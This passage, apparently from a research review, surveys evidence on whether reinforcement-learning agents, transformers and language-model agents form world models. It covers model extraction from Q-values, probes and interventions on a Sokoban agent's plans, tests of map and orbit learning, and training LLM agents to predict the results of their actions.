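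However, Richens and colleagues explain in an appendix that the agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned a transition model from its data and planned with it. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether choices can reveal a model that exists. It would be circular to use it as evidence that capable agents develop models on their own. At the greatest depth, twenty times as much experience cut the error by a factor of five, close to the factor of √20 ≈ 4.5 expected from the agents' own sampling errors, so the procedure was probably recovering the agents' models, including their errors.

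### Recovering a model from values

Letcher and colleagues avoided this circularity by training model-free agents with a neural-network version of Q-learning. They then used P-learning to fit a transition model to the agents' Q-values.

In Reacher, the agent had four goals, each to bring the arm's fingertip close to a certain point. None of the rewards depended on how fast the joints were turning. Even so, the extracted model predicted the joints' angles and speeds with a normalised mean squared error of 0.00012 (0 is perfect, and always predicting the average usually scores about 1). The researchers then trained policies entirely inside this model for three new goals: a point twice as far away as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. In the real environment, all three policies did almost as well as the best possible ones.

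An agent trained only on positions can encode velocity because its values depend on velocity. A fingertip moving towards the target will arrive sooner than one moving away from it, so the value of the next state contains information about the fingertip's velocity.

More surprisingly, the agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57. P-learning can probably tolerate such errors because it searches for next states that make the agent's values consistent with each other. If the agent overestimates both the value of an action and the value of the state it leads to, the two errors can largely cancel.

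In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent trained to reach four positions, and its error was 0.0067. They also extracted a model from a second agent, trained to reach four velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models.

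But the shared error could also come from the extraction. Both models were networks that initially predicted almost no change from one step to the next. In MountainCar this prediction is always close, since the car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 units long, so a low prediction error is weak evidence by itself. The policies trained inside the models are better evidence, because planning requires a model in which actions have effects.

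The third environment, FourRooms, is a grid with 68 open cells. It allowed a comparison with the theorems on how many reward functions are enough.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Reward on new goals after planning in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves by 90 degrees | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

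The result for the windy version depended on the researchers telling the solver that a move could end only in the current cell or one next to it, which left 5 unknown probabilities for each action instead of 68. In the teleporting version, 20 goals worked well even though the theorem requires 68, probably because moves from all the other cells were deterministic.

Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Larger networks may have improved both reward and model accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that better models caused better performance.

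These agents had unusually broad experience. Reacher episodes started from random joint angles and speeds, and the agents chose at least a tenth of their training actions at random. They also used hindsight experience replay, which normally relabels a past attempt as if the agent had been aiming for what it reached. The networks may therefore have learned about many more than four goals. Extraction would probably work less well for agents with narrower experience.

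### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Even if an outsider can calculate a model from an agent's values, the agent may not use that model to choose its actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the activations of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban to see what the agent computes. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

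The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for these predictions.

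Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples shown, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately with each extra round of computation.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether these plans affect behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. Each probe prediction, such as "never steps here", corresponds to a direction in the agent's memory. They added the "never" direction at the squares of the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route when they changed the last layer.

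| Intended change | Directions from the probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than Zhang's test of IRIS because the behaviour changed as the researchers intended. Zhang's test measured only how much the predictions changed.

Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to prove an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. An agent that responds consistently to changes in its representation of the world must already have a causal model, so a researcher who assumes this consistency is assuming the conclusion. Bush and colleagues didn't assume it, because their interventions could have failed, and interventions in random directions usually did.

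The experiment shows that the network predicts what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result, which is evidence of on-policy accuracy. Bush and colleagues didn't test whether the network could predict the effects of an arbitrary action outside the agent's plan, and their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples. They also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether typical agents learn to plan in typical environments.

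### Good directions from an incoherent map

Many probing studies test only whether a network represents the current state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can do this and still largely lack knowledge of how states connect, much as a driver can know which intersection they are at without knowing where the streets lead.

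One experiment trained transformers on driving directions from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. The networks learned to predict the next turn and received no reward, but they can act as goal-conditioned agents that drive to a given destination. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

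| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Network recognises the continuations that distinguish two places | 20% | 100% |
| Route is valid when a random legal turn replaces one turn in ten | 8% | 100% |

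The first row is rounded because both networks made occasional mistakes. Without detours, the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs. Its success depended on staying on the kind of route it had learned from.

Vafa and colleagues use an extreme example to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it does not track the state of the board.

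The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the directions given by the random-walk network. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers instead added random mistakes to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were more systematic than random mistakes.

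The two tests based on continuations count a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1% would count as a disagreement. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need such a cutoff. The detour test doesn't need one either, and it also shows a large difference between the two networks.

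Training data explains much of this difference. Someone who always takes the shortest route never finds out what happens after a wrong turn, which is the problem of closed-loop identification again. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games recovered the game's structure well, but one trained on championship games did not.

### Orbits without gravity

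Even a network that predicts accurately in new situations may not have learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits well even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force of gravity on a planet. If the network had learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to output the force correctly.

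Its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula to describe them and found nonsensical laws that differed depending on the data they used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, reports that the failure occurs even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

The original task didn't require a law of gravity, since Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them with forces. The test measures only how a network generalises from a few new examples, so it can't rule out that the network's activations contained some information about forces.

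In Othello, the same method showed that networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so a network that merges them, much like a value-equivalent model, loses information it may need later. This loss mattered in practice, because models that did better on this test also did better after further training on tasks that depended on the true state.

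### Language models that predict the results of their actions

Large language models learn from far more varied data than a network trained only on taxi routes, but they too can solve a task without tracking its state consistently. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. The other models' scores ranged from 8% for Llama 2 to 53% for the largest Qwen 1.5 model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

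Later studies directly measured predictions of what actions would do. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state in SciWorld, a set of science tasks in text form, with 57% accuracy, and with 73% accuracy when given three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, giving models examples raised accuracy only to the mid-50s in percent. Open models trained directly on records of actions and results reached 98% in SciWorld and 99% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since had several successors, which may predict better without such training.

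Even these small errors add up in a rollout. If they were independent and the model never recovered from one, a 30-step rollout with 98% accuracy per step would be completely correct only 55% of the time. *WMLLM* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that language models often predict well over short horizons but less reliably over long ones.

Language-model agents also make predictions while deciding what to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the written reasoning of an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the agent predicted what would happen next, it was right 69.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning on predicting the environment's responses, its accuracy rose to 78.3%. These figures cover only the steps where the agent made a prediction, so they don't measure how well it would predict the result of an arbitrary command.

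*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested whether learning to predict also improves an agent's actions. The method gives a language model a situation and a possible action, and lets it reason before predicting the next observation. The model receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the actual next observation, and 0 otherwise. A separate network measures this similarity. This training includes no reward for completing tasks.

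The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with software tools. Both are small models by current standards. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward only for correctly formatted predictions | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Reward for accurate predictions | 32.6% | 38.8% |
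| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Accurate predictions first, then completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The second row is a control that used the same data and amount of training as the third, so the improvement came from rewarding accurate predictions and not from extra exposure to the environment. After this training, the share of tool calls that were invalid on τ²-Bench fell from 25% to 9%. For comparison, GPT-5, a 2025 model that was not trained on either benchmark, completed 49% of the ALFWorld tasks and 59% of the τ²-Bench tasks.

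How a model learns to predict also matters. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the next observation word for word, without reasoning first, its success on ALFWorld dropped to 2.8%. They had also tried having another language model grade the predictions. In one case, it gave full marks to a prediction that the agent would see what was on a countertop, even though the prediction didn't name any objects.

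Even in the successful version, when a tool on τ²-Bench returned structured data, the model had to predict only which fields the reply would contain, not their values. An agent could therefore learn that a customer lookup returns a name and an address without being able to predict the actual name or address. Knowing which fields a tool returns is often enough to choose the right one.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) trains agents to be selective in this way. Before acting, the agent writes down what it believes about the environment and which open questions could change its next action. In ALFWorld and WebShop, this worked better than training agents to predict the whole next observation.
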